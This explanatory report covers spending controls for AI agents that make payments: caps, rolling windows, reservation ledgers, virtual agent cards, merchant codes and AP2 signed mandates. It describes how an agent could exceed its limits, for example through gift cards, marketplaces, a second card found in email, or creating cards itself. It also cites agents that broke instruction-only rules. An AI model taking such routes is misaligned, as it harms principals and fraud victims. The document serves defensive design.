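Lacking a legal identity hardly limits an agent that has a cooperative principal, as Luna did. An agent without a principal is much more constrained, because for every lease or bank account it must find a person who will take the risk and not steal the money.

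Routing purchases through a person also gives victims someone to pursue, but this helps only if the person can be found, knew enough to be at fault and can pay. A worker who carries out one harmless-looking errand may have done nothing wrong, and a company may have too little money. If an agent's LLC holds $1,000 and causes $50,000 of damage, the victim may recover only the $1,000, unless a member was personally at fault or a court disregards the company's separate legal status. Delaware's funding requirement addresses this problem, whereas an ordinary LLC usually has no minimum capital. Giving each agent its own LLC, as Crawford recommends, could therefore leave less money to compensate victims of each agent's mistakes.

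Identity checks do little to protect the principal from its own agent. If a stranger hijacked the agent Luna with a planted message, each payment would still come from an account in a real company's name, and the bank would charge that company.

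## What a spending cap bounds and what it leaves open

A spending cap limits how much of a company's money a hijacked agent can spend, whether per payment, per day or month, or in total. It does not limit how much harm that spending can cause.

### Four controls and what they might limit

Most rules for agent spending combine four kinds of control:

- An **amount limit** sets the most an agent can spend in one payment or over the life of a credential, such as $200 per purchase.
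- A **rate limit** sets the most it can spend in a period, or how many payments it can make, such as $500 a day or ten payments a week.
- A **scope restriction** limits whom the agent can pay, what it can buy or when.
- An **approval threshold** is a condition, usually an amount, beyond which a person has to approve the payment.

Dakota's *Amend a mandate* documents fields for nearly all of these on a payment platform whose agent features are still in early access. A customer can cap the amount of each payment and the total amount and number of payments per day, week or month, and can list up to 32 permitted payees. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes software that puts each payment through eight checks, including its amount, timing, recipient and the remaining budget. A payment that fails any check goes to the principal for approval, as does the first payment to a new recipient.

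A principal might want such rules to limit its own loss, the agent's reach or the harm to other people. These can come apart.

The loss is the simplest. If every payment counts toward a total cap of *B* dollars, the principal cannot lose more than *B* through payments. (Credit and contracts complicate this, because an agent may commit its principal to more than it has paid.)

A spending cap only partly limits what an agent can buy. It rules out expensive goods and large quantities, but the agent can still buy most kinds of goods.

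For harm to others, suppose the agent makes payments of *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, and each dollar of payment *i* causes *hᵢ* dollars' worth of harm. If no payment causes more than *h* dollars of harm per dollar spent, then

total harm = *h*₁*s*₁ + *h*₂*s*₂ + … ≤ *h* × *B*

The principal chooses *B*, but *h* depends on what the agent can buy. If the agent can buy only propane and stationery, the principal can sensibly guess *h*. If it can buy whatever anyone will sell, nobody knows *h*, so the inequality gives no usable limit.

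### A $20 purchase and a $1 million budget

Suppose a hijacked agent spends $20 on a month of email service and a domain name that differs by one letter from a building firm's. It sends invoices to the firm's customers, and one of them pays $40,000 into a fraudster's account. That customer has lost 2,000 times as much as the principal, who has lost only the $20.

A lower cap would have been a poor defence. To stop this purchase by amount alone, the principal would have had to set the cap below $20, which would also have stopped the propane order and most other useful purchases. The fraud also needed a convincing invoice, which a language model can write for almost nothing, and a customer who trusted the firm. Money bought the one thing still missing, so a cap would have stopped either the whole fraud or none of it, rather than reducing the harm in proportion.

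Now suppose a factory lets an agent spend up to $1 million a year, but only by paying the factory's own account with one electricity supplier. This cap is 50,000 times larger. The agent could still cost the factory a lot of money, for example by paying far in advance to a supplier that then goes bankrupt. But it can't buy a domain name, rent a server or hire anyone. It can only use the money to pay electricity bills early, late or twice, which gives it very little power over anyone else.

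The restriction works this well because of what the supplier sells. If the supplier also sold gift cards, let customers pay strangers' bills or sent refunds to any account they named, the agent could do much more under the same rule. A rule that permits payments only to RentAHuman also limits the agent to a single payee, but the agent could use that service to arrange almost any errand.

| Control | Principal's loss | Agent's reach | Harm to others |
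| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amount limit | Bounded, if the limit covers the total | Excludes expensive goods and large quantities | Bounded only if harm per dollar has a known ceiling |
| Rate limit | Bounded per period, but grows with time | Slows the agent and gives people time to notice | As above, for each period |
| Scope restriction | Not bounded by itself | Limited to what the permitted payees will do for money | Low if those payees sell nothing dangerous |
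| Approval threshold | Limits unreviewed spending, if it applies to a running total | Unchanged below the threshold | Depends on what the approver sees and notices |

### How much a daily cap permits

A per-payment limit alone does not cap total spending, since an agent with a $200 limit can make as many $200 payments as sellers will accept. A cap per period works better, but it usually allows more spending than the stated amount.

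Suppose the cap is *B* per window of length *W*, with a count that returns to zero at the end of each window. An agent can spend *B* in every window that its activity touches, including windows it touches only briefly. A stretch of time *T* can touch at most ⌈*T*/*W*⌉ + 1 windows, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, so

maximum spending in time *T* = *B* × (⌈*T*/*W*⌉ + 1)

An agent with a $500 daily cap that resets at midnight can spend $1,000 in four minutes without exceeding the cap, by spending $500 at 23:58 and another $500 at 00:02. Over 30 calendar days it can spend $15,000, and twenty agents that each have this cap can spend $300,000.

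A rolling window removes the reset at midnight. Before each payment, the software adds up the agent's spending over the preceding 24 hours, so an agent that spends its full $500 limit at 23:58 has to wait until 23:58 the next evening to spend more. Wang's system uses rolling daily, weekly and monthly totals. Dakota uses calendar windows and resets its daily count at midnight UTC. That is 4 p.m. in San Francisco in winter, so an agent could spend two days of a principal's budget there in one working afternoon.

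Rolling windows require the software to keep the time of every recent payment, and they make it harder for people to work out how much an agent has left to spend. They barely change the long-run total, which is still about $15,000 per agent per month. They help most against a fast attack that someone will discover within hours.

The possible loss under a rate limit depends on how long the spending goes unnoticed. If the principal checks the account once a week, an agent with a $500 calendar-day cap can spend up to $4,000 between checks, because a seven-day interval can overlap eight calendar days. A rolling 24-hour cap of the same size permits about $3,500. If the principal never checks, total spending is unlimited unless there is also a lifetime limit or an expiry date.

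Small details in how software counts spending can matter more than the choice of time window. Dakota's documentation warns that a cap of 10,000 per payee, with three permitted payees, allows 30,000 in total. With the maximum of 32 payees, it would allow 320,000. Dakota keeps a signed record, called a mandate, of what an agent may pay. Customers originally could raise a limit only by cancelling the mandate and creating another, which started counting from zero. An agent that had spent 9,000 of its 10,000 monthly limit could then spend another 20,000 under a new 20,000 limit, for a total of 29,000 in one month. Customers can now amend a mandate and keep the old count, so the same agent would have 11,000 left.

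### Why a shared budget needs a shared count

The principal of those twenty agents may have intended a limit of $500 a day for all of them together. A $500 cap on each agent does not enforce that limit, even if each agent carefully tracks its own spending. *Global Coherence* (2026), a paper on teams of agents, proves that agents which check only their own spending cannot protect a shared budget. For example, if two agents share a budget of 10 and cannot see each other's payments, each can correctly calculate that its own payment of 6 is within the budget, yet together they spend 12.

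The paper offers two remedies. One is a central ledger that checks the total before each payment. The other is to divide the budget into separate quotas that add up to the whole, which gives each of the twenty agents $25 per day. Either remedy lowers the monthly maximum from $300,000 to $15,000, but under quotas no agent can make a $180 propane purchase in one payment, even on days when the other nineteen spend nothing.

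A central ledger can still allow overspending if the software checks the cap and records the payment in separate steps. Suppose the daily cap is $500, the ledger shows $300 spent, and two agents each request $150 at the same moment. The software reads $300 for the first request and approves it because the new total would be $450. Before recording that payment, it reads $300 for the second request and approves it for the same reason. Both payments go through, bringing the total to $600.

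In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) reproduced this error with three sub-agents calling a language model at the same time. The shared cap was 60 units, each a thousandth of a cent, and each call cost 23 units. Without a lock on the count, all three calls passed the check in all 30 trials, bringing the total to 69 units. With a lock, or with the budget divided beforehand, this never happened. Because the settings made the trials nearly identical, they clearly demonstrate that the error can occur but don't estimate how often real systems fail.

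Khan also collected 63 confirmed cases of agent software overrunning its budget, including one user's report of about $2,150 in unintended charges. Because Khan searched for projects with such problems, the cases are evidence that overruns recur, but not of how common they are. The charges were for model use. Purchases from shops are slower than model calls, so there are fewer chances for a collision, but each mistake can cost far more than a fraction of a cent.

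Counting only finished payments causes a similar error. *APEX* (2026), a design for agents that buy access to online services, calculates the day's spending from payments already settled or used. This works if payments settle within moments. Card payments often take days to settle, so a rule that ignored approved but unsettled charges could let an agent spend its daily budget many times over.

### Reserving the money first

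The standard remedy is to set the money aside before paying. It works like this:

1. The agent requests a payment and states the most it could cost.
2. The ledger adds that amount to everything already spent or reserved. If the sum is within the cap, it records a reservation; otherwise it refuses. It does all this as one atomic step, meaning that no other request can intervene halfway through.
3. The payment service sends the payment.
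4. If the payment succeeds, the ledger records the actual cost and releases any excess. If the payment has definitely failed, it releases the whole reservation.
5. If the outcome is unknown, the money stays reserved.

As long as no payment exceeds its reservation, the total cannot exceed the cap, whatever order the requests arrive in. In the $500 example, the first agent's reservation raises the total to $450, and the ledger rejects the second agent's request.

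*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) applies this to company payments. In its example, an agent may pay approved cloud-service vendors up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. Two requests for $4,000 arrive together when only $5,000 of the month's budget remains. The ledger handles them one after the other and reserves money only for the first. A $50,000 request for a new vendor goes to two people for approval, and the ledger provisionally reserves the money beforehand so that nobody else can use it while they decide. The authors are executives of ChainIT, which sells the system. Despite its title, the paper describes an architecture and contains no mathematical proof or experiment. The method in the example is sound, but the paper is not evidence that ChainIT's software carries it out correctly.

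Step 5 is the easiest to get wrong. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example with two workers, A and B, who may make one payment each. B makes its payment. A sends its own, but the reply gets lost. After a timeout, the software assumes A has failed and returns A's share to the common budget, and B spends it on a second payment. Then A's original payment goes through. Every step looked reasonable, but the workers have made three payments on a budget for two.

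Under Zhu and Wang's rules, a timeout never frees reserved money. The money stays reserved until the system has authentic confirmation of the payment, proof that it did not and cannot happen, or a decision to write the money off for good. They prove that these rules keep spending within the budget through crashes, repeated messages and late payments, provided that every payment passes through the controlled gateway and records survive a crash. They also ran limited automated checks and tests with deliberate crashes. Finally, they show that agents that lose contact with the ledger can keep spending safely only from shares the ledger set aside for each beforehand, because otherwise two isolated agents might spend the same dollar.

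A payment request that gets no reply also makes it harder to stop an agent. *TrustBound* (Nandi, Bose et al., 2026) describes a travel business whose agent requests a $200 hotel payment and gets no reply, so the business pauses the agent. The payment may still go through minutes later, and lowering the agent's cap to zero would not recall it. Before closing the trip's accounts, the business has to know which payments have gone through and whether any still could.

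Their solution is to record each payment before giving it permission to proceed, and then to close the record to new entries. Once every recorded payment has finished or permanently lost its permission, no more money can leave. If the payment provider reports truthfully, its reports then establish which payments took place. Nandi and colleagues proved this in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. The proof covers which payments took place but not their amounts, so it does not establish that a trip's spending stays within $500.

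A separate part of their software reserves budget atomically and keeps claimed money reserved. If an agent has claimed $300 of a $500 trip budget, that $300 stays unavailable even after the business withdraws the allowance. They tested this part but did not prove it correct. They also tested the payment service on 864 orderings of events and 84 cases with several workers running at once, all with a simulated payment provider. An early version failed six of the 84 cases because one worker applied an out-of-date reply after another had recorded the final outcome, and the software treated two truthful reports as contradictory. They fixed the error, which shows how easily such ledgers can go wrong even when designed carefully.

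An agent that can create sub-agents could raise its total budget by creating more of them if each came with its own $500 cap. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) prevents this by deducting each sub-agent's allowance from its parent's. If a parent with $500 gives a sub-agent $200, it keeps $300, so the total stays at $500 however many sub-agents there are.

An earlier version of Concordat accepted negative allowances, so a parent agent with $500 could give a sub-agent −$100 and end up with $600. Sikaroudi fixed this, along with a fault that let agents continue after their dollar budget had run out. Concordat has no price data, so the application that uses it has to report each dollar charge.

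Sikaroudi's experiments tested a different rule, that an airline's agent must get a clear "yes" from the customer before changing a booking. When simulated customers pushed back, an agent with this rule only in its instructions broke it in 13 of 50 tasks using GPT-4.1, and in 29 of 128 attempts using Claude Haiku 5.5. An agent whose software withheld the booking tools until the customer said "yes" never broke it, but that result was guaranteed because the software and the scoring used the same test for a "yes". The first agent's failures suggest that a principal who writes "spend no more than $500 a day" only in an agent's instructions does not really have a cap. *Agent Contracts* (2026) also distinguishes soft limits, which a model may ignore, from hard limits, which outside software enforces.

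All these designs assume that every payment passes through the ledger, and the principal has to ensure that it does. If the agent finds a second card number in its principal's email, the ledger will not record payments made with that card.

### What tight caps cost

A cap low enough to prevent serious losses will also prevent some useful purchases. In Khan's experiment, a budget of 60 units could have paid for two of the three calls. With a lock, only one went through, because the software reserved 31 units for a call that cost 23. With the budget divided into three shares of 20, none went through. Raising the total to 100 let all three through, at an actual cost of 69. Across a larger set of calls, Khan's standard method reserved a mean of about six times the actual cost and a median of two and a half times.

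It is hard to reserve the right amount for a model call because its exact cost isn't known beforehand. A shop normally states its price, so the amount reserved for a purchase is little more than the amount spent. Payments that get no response cause more trouble, since a ledger with cautious rules may hold the money for days even if the purchase never happened.

There is very little direct evidence on how much useful buying a cap prevents. Wang's target is for AESP to block at least 90% of unauthorised payments while stopping or referring at most 5% of legitimate ones. Wang presents this as a hypothesis to be tested later.

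The usual way to relax a tight cap is to let a person approve exceptions. This works only if the person reads the requests, and repeated requests make that less likely. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve.

In the largest experiment, reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked permission for its commands. At one point a clearly dangerous command appeared in place of an ordinary one, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most manual approvals with an automatic check, and the testers were not risking their own files. People might look harder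 at a request to spend their own money. But the fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with fatigue, and there is no obvious reason why approving purchases would be different.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) examines a setting closer to everyday purchases. In it, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. Another first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, including spending money. A third relied on an automatic reviewer.

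The people who set rules mostly postponed the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They received an average of 10.9 requests, compared with 18 for the group that reviewed everything, but blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through in their group, they had approved 133 themselves.

Fatigue cannot easily explain this, because the group with fewer requests did worse. Perhaps having set rules made people feel the system was already protecting them. They may also have been happy with some of the extra actions, since Yan counted anything outside the original request as overreach. Either way, an approval threshold that sends fewer payments to a person does not guarantee that the person will judge them better.

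The content of an approval request may matter as much as its frequency. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the user had switched to approving everything automatically, and in 31, including some of the same cases, the request was unclear about what the command would do. Anthropic's users approve 97% of requests for single commands but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Attention is not the only reason for this gap, because a plan also gives people more to object to, including matters of taste. Still, the gap suggests that a principal would do better to review a whole shopping list once than to confirm twelve payments separately.

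Applying the threshold to a running total also helps. An agent that needs approval only for single payments above $100 can make five payments of $99 without review. If it instead needs approval once its unreviewed spending for the day would pass $100, splitting payments doesn't help it avoid review, and the principal's unreviewed loss stays at or below $100 a day. Asking about every new payee, as Wang's system does, is a better way to limit reach, because new sellers give the agent new kinds of goods to buy. In both cases, the person approving the payment needs to see the order itself, including the delivery address, as well as the payee and the amount.

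## Virtual cards and merchant restrictions

A person who approves a purchase can read the order first. The issuer of a virtual card normally has to decide without seeing it.

### How an issuer applies a card's rules

Stripe's *Issuing for agents* shows that when an agent tries to pay with a Stripe card, the request includes the amount and the seller's name, city, country and four-digit merchant category code. Stripe checks these against fixed rules that the card's owner has set. According to Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*, the owner can limit the amount per payment or per period, and can allow or block categories and countries. Rules for individual merchants, based on their ID numbers, are still in a private trial. Mastercard's *Spend Controls* lists further options for business cards, including an expiry date and limits on the number of payments and the time of day.

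If a charge passes the fixed rules, Stripe can ask the owner's software to approve or decline it. The owner can attach notes to the card, such as the order number and the expected supplier, and the software can check the charge against them. By default, the software has two seconds to respond before Stripe applies the card's default rules. If only the owner's software checks the supplier's name, a slow server could let through a payment to the wrong supplier.

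The request can also show whether the billing address typed at checkout matches the one on file, but this check does not catch a wrong delivery address.

Stripe documents several exceptions to these rules. Its spending totals can lag by up to 30 seconds, long enough for a fast agent to make several payments. A limit on one category also doesn't restrict the others. Stripe gives a new card a default limit of $500 a day, but only if the owner sets no spending limit. An owner who sets only a $40 weekly limit on fast food therefore seems to lose the $500 default, leaving just a $10,000 limit per payment on everything else.

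A merchant can sometimes charge a card without asking for approval, which is called a force post. In an example from Stripe's *Issuing lifecycle controls*, Stripe cancels a single-use card after a $15 payment. A force post for $5 then arrives, and the card networks' rules require Stripe to pay it, though the owner can dispute the charge. Mercury's *Adding a merchant lock* warns that force posts can also bypass a card's restriction to one merchant. Because the merchant starts a force post, this exception increases the owner's possible loss more than it expands what the agent can do.

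Freezing a card doesn't stop payments that the issuer has already approved. Stripe's *Issuing transactions* explains that spending rules and card status do not apply when a merchant collects an approved charge, which hotels and airlines may do up to 31 days later. (Some charges also settle above the approved amount.)

### The agent cards of 2026

In 2026, several financial companies launched cards for AI agents. PYMNTS's *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* (2026) names Ramp, Mercury, Corpay and Sunrate. These products differ in who creates the card, where it works and how long it lasts.

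Mercury's *Agent cards* describes a reusable card that works with any online seller that takes Mastercard, up to a daily, weekly or monthly limit. Only a person can create the card, raise its limit or unfreeze it. The page lists no merchant restrictions and says finer controls will come later, but PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026) reports that the company chooses the eligible merchants and categories. The difference may come from Mercury's separate budget feature, which, according to *Budgets*, can restrict spending to named merchants or types of merchant.

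Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, creates a new card number for each purchase an AI agent makes. According to Ramp's *Agent Cards*, the number works at one merchant, up to the amount the agent requested, and expires after the first approved charge or after 12 hours. The money comes from a fund the agent's user already has permission to spend, and Ramp's *Payments* says the agent follows that fund's limits, merchant rules and approvals.

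Corpay, a business payments company, lets approved agents create virtual cards within their company's existing controls, as Bacudo (2026) reports in *Corpay launches Agent Card for AI business payments*. Some of these payments do not require a person to start each one, according to The Paypers' *Corpay launches Agent Card for AI driven payments*.

Stripe also offers a one-time card through Link, its consumer wallet. Under the procedure in Stripe's *Enable agents to spend*, the agent names an amount and a seller and explains the purchase in at least 100 characters. The agent receives a card number only if the customer approves within 30 minutes. Raising the amount requires another approval.

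| Card | Who creates it | Where it works | How long it lasts | Does a person approve each purchase? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mercury | A person | Online sellers that take Mastercard, subject to any company restrictions | Reusable | No |
| Ramp | Ramp, when the agent asks | One merchant | One approved charge or 12 hours | Only if the fund's rules require it |
| Corpay | An approved agent | Wherever the company's controls allow | Depends on the controls | Not necessarily |
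| Stripe's Link | Stripe, after approval | The seller in the request | One purchase | Yes |

Over a month, an agent that can keep requesting narrow cards can buy much the same things as it could with one broad card, unless the fund behind the cards has narrow rules or a person approves each request. For example, a $5,000 Ramp card that works at one shop and expires the same day is much more restricted than a Mercury card with a $5,000 monthly limit, but the agent can request another Ramp card for a different shop the next day. Single-use numbers protect better against a thief who copies the number than against an agent that can request another.

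For now, Link requires a person's approval. Hill writes in *Giving agents the ability to pay* that Stripe plans to let customers set limits and choose when agents can act without further approval. A Link customer could then allow a similar series of purchases.

A card's spending limit also doesn't restrain an agent that can raise it or create more cards on its own. Mercury doesn't let agents create cards because an agent could make many and spend on all of them at once. Anthropic's *Privacy.com* describes a connection between Claude and a virtual card service whose tools let the AI create cards, unpause them and update their spending limits. An owner who uses tools like these needs a confirmation step or a separate limit on the account.

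### What a category code describes

Merchants' banks assign category codes under the card networks' rules. Under Visa's *Merchant Data Standards Manual* (2025), the code describes a merchant's primary business, measured by annual sales. In one of the manual's examples, a shop sells books, stationery, newspapers and music CDs. Books bring in the most money, so the whole shop gets the code for bookshops. An agent whose card works only at bookshops can therefore still buy CDs there.

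Some codes are even less informative. A company that sells through catalogues or by phone gets a direct-marketing code, whatever it sells. Codes can also be wrong. Digital Transactions' *Miscoded Merchants Can Be a Seven-Figure Mistake* says that too many payment firms accept them without checking. Its author works for a payment-risk management company and so benefits from concern about the problem.

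Ramp blocks agent purchases under 13 merchant category codes, including those for pharmacies, betting and cryptocurrency sellers. Visa's manual classes the same 13 as "high integrity risk" in some or all online sales. Such a list helps keep agents away from sellers that could cause legal trouble, but it omits most of the sellers that expand what an agent can do, such as those under Visa's code for marketplaces.

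The list can also block harmless purchases. Visa treats code 4816, for computer network and information services, as high-risk only when the merchant sells access to file-sharing services, while Ramp blocks every merchant with that code. Ramp's documentation suggests asking an agent to renew a domain name, but whether the payment goes through presumably depends on which code the registrar's bank chose.

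Country restrictions are similarly indirect. Visa's manual describes a British company that sells shoes online and runs its Latin American business from Brazil. The company may give Brazil as its location for sales in that region, so a card restricted to British merchants could be declined for those sales even though the company is British.

Restrictions on named merchants are more precise, but blocking merchants does little to limit what an agent can buy. Mercury's *Blocking a merchant on your cards* says customers can block about 900 merchants, but an agent can usually buy the same thing elsewhere. A list of permitted merchants limits the agent much more, unless one of those merchants sells almost everything.

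### When a permitted merchant sells almost anything

A marketplace is the simplest example. Visa's rules allow it to put only its own name on a charge, not the seller's, and to use the general marketplace code. When it does, the issuer cannot tell whether a $40 charge was for a textbook or a drone part.

Digital wallets can hide more from the card's issuer. When someone adds money to a wallet, the charge shows the wallet company's name. The agent can then spend the balance at other shops, and the issuer receives no request for those purchases. A wallet that charges the card for each purchase as it happens has to show the shop's name as well.

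Payment facilitators, which handle card payments for other merchants, should cause less trouble because they must give each merchant the code for its own business and show the merchant's name, either alone or after the facilitator's. But if an owner permits every charge that begins with the facilitator's name, that rule allows all of the facilitator's merchants.

An agent can use gift cards to get around most restrictions on a virtual card. Suppose it may spend $200 at a supermarket that sells gift cards for a large online marketplace. If it buys a $200 gift card, the issuer will normally see only a supermarket purchase. The agent can then spend the $200 at the marketplace in as many payments as it likes, even after the virtual card expires. The virtual card's restrictions on merchant, category, country, number of uses and expiry date don't apply to this spending. Only the $200 limit still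 holds, because the gift card costs at least as much as it can buy.

An agent restricted to a list of permitted merchants can potentially also buy from any merchant that accepts something sold by a listed merchant as payment, then from any merchant that accepts something sold there, and so on. In the example, the agent can go from the supermarket to the marketplace, and then to any merchant whose gift cards the marketplace sells. Adding a second supermarket to the list would hardly change the agent's reach, but removing gift cards from the first would greatly reduce it. How much the list restricts the agent therefore depends on the most general-purpose item for sale at any permitted merchant.

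Freelance marketplaces have the same effect, since a hired worker can act in their own name on an agent's behalf. Someone may refuse at any step; a shop may limit gift card purchases, for example. An owner should still check whether a merchant sells stored money, other companies' goods or people's time before permitting it.

### A card for renewing software licences

Suppose a company's agent has to renew 20 licences for a design program at $60 each, or $1,200 in total. The company gives it a single-use card that works only at the software's publisher, in the publisher's country. The card is valid for one week and has a limit of $1,300, which leaves $100 for tax.

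The agent renews the 20 licences with the publisher for $1,200, and the issuer approves the payment. If the agent then tries to pay again by mistake, the issuer declines because the card allows only one payment. But the issuer would also have approved the first payment if the agent had bought 20 new licences and let the old ones lapse.

**A cheaper offer from another seller.** A reseller offers the same licences for $950. The issuer declines the purchase because the company permitted only the publisher. If the company had restricted the card only to software shops, the issuer would approve it, since the reseller has the right code and the price is below the limit. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) likewise says that a company's approval of a renewal with a named supplier does not cover a lower quote from another seller. The offer may be a bargain, or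 the licences may be invalid. The card's rules cannot distinguish between the two, so the agent should take the offer to a person.

The publisher's checkout page offers an unwanted upgrade to a premium plan at $80 per licence. The agent tries to buy 20 premium licences for $1,600, but the issuer declines the payment because it is over the limit. The agent then buys 15 for $1,200. The issuer approves this payment, which has the same amount, merchant, category and country as the correct renewal. Five employees lose access to the program. Lowering the limit to exactly $1,200 would not prevent this, and would block the correct renewal if the publisher added tax.

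**A purchase through a marketplace.** The publisher also sells the licences for $1,200 on a large marketplace. If the charge carries the marketplace's name, the issuer declines it, even though the product and price are right. To allow the purchase, the company would have to permit the marketplace, and the agent could then use the same card to buy $1,200 of office chairs or gift cards there.

| Purchase | Card for the publisher only | Card that also permits the marketplace | Would a list of items help? |
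| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 standard licences, $1,200 | Approved | Approved | Yes, to confirm that it is a renewal |
| Reseller's offer, $950 | Declined | Declined | Not needed to stop it |
| 20 premium licences, $1,600 | Declined | Declined | Not needed to stop it |
| 15 premium licences, $1,200 | Approved | Approved | Yes, the only way to stop it |
| The right licences on the marketplace, $1,200 | Declined | Approved | Yes, to tell them from other goods |
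| Office chairs on the marketplace, $1,200 | Declined | Approved | Yes, the only way to stop it if the marketplace is permitted |

Many software companies renew licences by charging a stored card, but Ramp's agent cards don't support stored-card or recurring charges. The agent would have to go through checkout each year with a new card number. That prevents surprise renewals, but a missed renewal could leave all 20 employees without the program. A reusable Mercury card allows automatic renewal, but the software company could also automatically charge a higher price, up to the card's limit.

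Card payments can include a list of the items bought, but it tends to arrive too late to block the payment. In Stripe's *Capture a test-mode authorization*, the line items arrive when the merchant collects the money, and Stripe describes them as optional for the merchant. The buying company could use them to notice the 15 premium licences and ask for a refund.

Link can show the customer a list of items before payment, but the agent writes that list, and Stripe does not require one. A confused or hijacked agent could list 20 standard licences, get approval for $1,200 and then buy 15 premium licences from the same publisher. To catch the difference before payment, someone would have to compare the approved items with the shop's own record of the basket. Item-level mandates are meant to make that comparison possible.

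## Agent payment protocols and signed mandates

To check a basket against what the customer approved, a shop needs a copy of the approval that the agent could not have altered. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides this through mandates, which are digitally signed records of what an agent is authorised to buy or pay. The signer uses a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine and the text unchanged.

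Google announced AP2 in September 2025. According to Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, version 0.2 added purchases that an agent makes while the user is away. Google released that version the same day it gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association best known for passkeys, which announced the contribution on 28 April (FIDO Alliance, 2026). AP2's documentation still described version 0.2 in late August, and no successor seems to have appeared since. Members from Visa and Mastercard chair the FIDO Alliance group that is developing the payment specifications further.

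AP2's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes sample agents that anyone can run with simulated payment firms. There is little public evidence yet of how the protocol performs with real money.

### Five roles and two mandates

The main specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides a purchase among five roles:

- The **shopping agent** finds the product, assembles the order and makes the purchase.
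- The **trusted surface** is a screen, perhaps in a banking app or a browser, that shows the user the terms, obtains consent and creates the signed mandates.
- The **credential provider**, such as a digital wallet, holds the user's payment methods and releases a token for one purchase.
- The **merchant** supplies the order and checks that the agent may buy those items.
- The **merchant payment processor** checks that the token belongs to this order and handles the payment.

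One company can play several or all of these five roles. If the same firm supplies the agent, the trusted surface and the credential provider, most of the checking happens inside that firm.

The trusted surface must not use a language model. The merchant, processor and credential provider may use one, but every check must run in deterministic code, which always gives the same output for the same input. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* bases these rules on the assumption that nobody can currently prevent prompt injection, so it treats every model and agent as a potential attacker.

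A checkout mandate records what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate records how much the agent may pay, to whom, and from which card or account. This mandate goes to the credential provider, the processor and sometimes the card network. To link the two, the merchant signs the finished order, and both mandates include the order's hash, a short code that changes if any character of the order changes. A thief who steals a payment mandate for shoes therefore cannot attach it to an order for a laptop.

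Either kind of mandate can be open or closed. A closed mandate covers one finished order. An open mandate sets conditions for an order that does not exist yet, such as buying a pair of shoes once the price falls below $100.

The merchant also needs a reason to believe that the signature came from the user. AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes two methods. In the first, an outside issuer that the merchant trusts gives the user a digital credential for signing mandates. In the second, the company that provides the agent signs after the user consents, and each merchant has to decide whether to trust that company. The second method is simpler, but a dishonest or hacked provider could sign mandates that no user ever saw.

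### A purchase while the user is away

When the user is present, they approve the finished order and sign the closed mandates themselves. AP2's designers concede that an ordinary checkout page can often do this job just as well. The protocol adds more when the user is absent:

1. The user describes the task, and the agent drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate.
2. The trusted surface displays both drafts. The user consents, for example with a fingerprint, and the surface signs them. The signed mandates name the agent's public key, so they are useless to a thief who lacks the agent's private key.
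3. The user leaves. The agent finds a suitable offer, and the merchant signs the order.
4. The agent writes closed mandates for that order and signs them with its own key.
5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, which compares them and issues a token for this purchase.
6. The agent sends the token and both checkout mandates to the merchant, which checks the order against the user's conditions and starts the payment.
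7. The processor checks that the token, the mandates and the order belong together. The processor and the merchant then return signed receipts.

If a recipient's software doesn't recognise a condition, the recipient must treat that condition as failed. The agent can then ask the user to return and approve the finished order directly.

The agent drafts the mandate's conditions in step 1. If the user asks for 20 standard licences and the agent mistakenly writes "premium", a user who doesn't read the draft carefully may sign it anyway. The signature will be valid, and every later check will compare the purchase against the wrong conditions.

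### The sample mandate

The sample transaction in the AP2 specification is the purchase of a pair of gold sneakers. *Payment Mandate* shows the payment, and *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* shows the matching checkout. The user approves a payment of up to $200 to one shop, Demo Merchant, and the approval expires after one hour. Thirteen seconds after the approval, the agent signs a closed payment mandate for $199, and six seconds later it signs the closed checkout mandate.

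The table lists the main conditions that AP2 defines and their values in the sample.

| Condition | What it limits | In the sample | Who checks it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allowed payees | Who may receive the money | Demo Merchant | Credential provider, and the network if involved |
| Allowed instruments | Which card or account pays | Not set | The same |
| Amount range | The size of one payment | $0 to $200 | The same |
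| Execution date | The earliest and latest payment dates | Not set, though the mandate expires after an hour | The same |
| Recurrence | How often, and how many times, the agent may pay | Not set | The same |
| Budget | The total of all payments | Not set | The same |
| Allowed merchants | Where the agent may buy | Demo Merchant | Merchant |
| Line items | Which products, and how many of each | One pair of the gold sneakers | Merchant |

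Of two further conditions, one limits which firms may start a bank transfer for the user, and the other ties the open payment mandate to its open checkout mandate. The sample includes the second condition, and the processor checks it.

The $199 order passes every test. If the shop had raised the price to $201, the credential provider would have refused to issue a token. The payment mandate contains only a hash of the order, so the credential provider would not have noticed if the agent had chosen different sneakers at $199, and the merchant would have had to refuse the order.

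In the software renewal, a line-items condition for 20 standard licences would require the publisher to reject the 15 premium licences that a virtual card allowed. The company could also allow purchases from the marketplace without allowing every product sold there.

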